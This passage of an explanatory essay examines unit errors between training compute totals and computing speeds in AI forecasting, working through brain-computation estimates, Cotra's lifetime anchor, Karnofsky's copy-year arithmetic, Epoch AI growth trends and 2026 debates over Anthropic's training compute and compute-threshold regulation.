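Later models have overtaken the brain on this measure. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 50 times the 10^25 FLOP a brain performs in 30 years. The writer's conclusion would therefore be more reasonable about Grok 4, although the argument would still be wrong.

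A LessWrong user made a similar error in a 2023 question. The user had read that training GPT-3 took about 10^23 "FLOPS" over some months, and calculated that training it in one second would take 10^30. But 10^23 was the total for the whole run, so training GPT-3 in one second would take about 10^23 FLOP/s. The user had treated the total as a speed and multiplied it by the training time, about 10^7 seconds.

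The user then compared GPT-3's supposed range of 10^15 to 10^30 with the speeds that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had proposed in 2008 for emulating a brain in real time. Those speeds ranged from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for one that tracks individual molecules. The user asked whether the overlap was a coincidence.

Several people caught the mistake. One replied that GPT-3's training figure was a total, and that a fair comparison would use either two speeds or two cumulative amounts. Another called it a "type error", a programmer's term for using the wrong kind of value. A third also doubted the 10^15 figure. GPT-3 needs roughly 10^12 FLOP per token, so 10^15 looked like the amount for a passage of about a thousand tokens. At one token per second, GPT-3 would need only 10^12 FLOP/s, a hundredth to a thousandth of what this commenter thought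 plausible for the brain. Neither end of the user's range was GPT-3's running speed. The range also spanned a factor of 10^15, so the overlap wasn't surprising.

### Converting between brain speeds and training compute

Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation, made for Open Philanthropy, is a speed. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. The method he trusted most starts from the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse passes on a signal once every one to ten seconds, the brain handles 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

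Ajeya Cotra needed an amount, because she was forecasting when developers would be able to train an AI system that transforms the world. In one of her comparisons, the "lifetime anchor", the training compute equals what a human brain performs between birth and age 32, as Epoch AI explains in a summary of her work. Thirty-two years are about 10^9 seconds, so Carlsmith's central figure gives

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP.

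His range of speeds becomes a range of amounts, from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gets about 10^27 FLOP from the lifetime comparison, which would require a brain speed of 10^18 FLOP/s. It considers even that low, because machines tend to be less efficient than their counterparts in nature, and reports Cotra's median as about 10^28. The conversion is simple, and the disagreement is about which inputs to use and what adjustments to make afterwards. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% weight, so an error in it would have had a limited effect on her overall forecast.

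Cotra measured the computation needed to run a model in FLOP per "subjective second", where a subjective second is as much thinking as a person does in a second. Making a model think ten times as fast takes ten times the FLOP/s, but the same FLOP per subjective second.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used Cotra's work to estimate how many copies of a human-level AI its developer could run. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that each copy needs 10^14 FLOP/s:

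10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s per copy = 10^16 copy-seconds, or about 317 million copy-years.

Karnofsky therefore says the compute used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The units and arithmetic are correct, but the inputs are much less certain. He assumes each copy needs a tenth of the FLOP/s in Cotra's central estimate, and using her figure with the same training compute would give 32 million copy-years. Karnofsky chose inputs that fit an early arrival of such AI, around 2036, and says Cotra's central assumptions for both running speed and training compute would give a higher total.

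A copy-year is one copy running for a year, so the same 10^30 FLOP could run 317 million copies for a year or 3.8 billion for a month. The speed of the available computers limits how many can run at once. Running 317 million at once takes 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. That is over 20 times the peak speed of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest data centre in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Someone who mistook the 10^30 FLOP for the speed of the developer's computers would conclude that 10^16 copies could run at once, more than a million for every person alive.

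### Growth in chip speed and in training compute

Forecasters often extend past growth into the future, and training compute has grown far faster than chip speed. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of the largest language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, while the 16-bit speed of AI chips has grown by only 36% a year. Over six years, these rates would multiply training compute by about 16,000 and chip speed by about six.

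The gap arises because developers also use more chips and run them for longer. Epoch AI separated these causes for the largest models released since 2018, a slightly different sample in which training compute grew a little more slowly:

| | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 5.6× |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 14× |
| Training time | 1.53× | 8.4× |
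| Training compute | 4.17× | 1,260× |

The growth factors for the three causes multiply to about 3.6x a year, less than the 4.17x measured directly, because Epoch AI doesn't have every figure for every model. Utilisation may have added another 10% a year, but Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models and left it out.

A forecaster who looked only at chip speed would have expected training compute to grow 5.6-fold in five years, but it grew more than a thousandfold. Using the speed of whole clusters, which accounts for the number of chips, gives a closer estimate of about 77-fold. This is still too low because speed doesn't account for training time, which also grew.

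Forecasts also need to account for training time, because it can't keep growing at its current rate. Epoch AI estimates that the largest language models' training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. Chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer would do better to start a shorter run later. On current trends, runs will reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year. After three years, training compute would be 46 times its starting level instead of 125 times. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but a forecaster has to treat training time and computing speed separately to consider whether they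 will.

### Why fast hardware doesn't reveal the size of a training run

Outsiders often have to estimate training compute because developers don't publish it. *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion piece in a computer science magazine, found that none of the prize-winning papers at three major AI conferences in 2021 stated training compute unambiguously. The piece asks researchers to report the total in FLOP and says that naming the hardware and training time is not an acceptable substitute.

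In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train the company's Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he credited rapid progress in algorithms.

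The speed of a company's hardware sets only a very loose limit on how much computation a training run could have used. At 40% utilisation, a data centre the size of Colossus 2 would perform 10^26 FLOP in just under two days, and 46 times as much in 90 days. Developers also use their chips for experiments, training other models and answering customers' requests, so any one run accounts for only part of that computation.

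Spending figures have the same limitation. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. A breakdown by purpose would be more useful to a forecaster. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies measure three things, one of which is the allocation of compute.

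Kaplan's statement led at least one outside forecaster to revise an estimate. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, which he described as about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need 88 days. Nesov now thinks that 25,000 H100s' worth, in 16-bit arithmetic, is more likely. Half as many chips, each running at half the speed, would perform a quarter as much computation in the same 88 days, or 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which fits Kaplan's figure. Nesov changed his estimate because he had new information about the training run, not because he had confused amounts with speeds.

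Nesov was replying to backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), who thought Kaplan's figure was bad news for international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters. If leading models need less than 10^26 FLOP, smaller clusters can train them. The size needed depends on the time available. At 40% utilisation, it takes about 32,000 chips of 10^15 FLOP/s to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, but only 8,000 to do it in a year. An agreement that covered only clusters above a certain speed would therefore have to account for slower ones that run for longer. Nesov was less worried, because the most dangerous capabilities might still need more than 10^26 FLOP.

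Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, concluded that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone could miss capable models, and said that Anthropic had been recommending 10^25 since June, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

### How much harm a unit error could do

Forecasts about AI are already very uncertain, but a unit error by a factor of 10^7 to 10^9 is larger than the uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. His main range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, spans a factor of 10^4, and even the 10^21 FLOP/s that he thought unlikely to be necessary is only 10^6 times his central figure. The speeds in Sandberg and Bostrom's table span a much larger factor, 10^28, but the table covers levels of detail that may be unnecessary for matching what a brain can do.

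If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, overestimating the amount that AGI needs by a factor of 10^7 pushes the predicted date back by ten years, and a factor of 10^9 pushes it back by about thirteen. Cotra's method also counts improvements in algorithms, which, as *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains, make each operation more valuable for training. Epoch AI estimates that progress at about threefold a year. Combining the two gives fifteenfold growth a year and shortens the delays to about six and eight years. Forecasters already disagree by that much, but a forecaster who is unsure about the brain can give a wide range of dates, whereas an unnoticed unit error shifts the whole range.

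Professional forecasters seem less likely to make this error than people arguing informally. The two clear examples come from a chat server and a forum question, and other readers spotted both. Carlsmith, Cotra and Karnofsky all keep amounts and speeds apart. Heim's appendix used the wrong unit to describe a forecasting model, but this didn't change the model's results. People who build forecasts have to multiply by a time or divide by a speed explicitly, and a missing factor of 10^7 tends to produce an absurd answer. They are more likely to make smaller errors, like the one in Nesov's first estimate, which was about four times too high if his revision is right. At fivefold growth a year, a factor of four is about ten months of progress.
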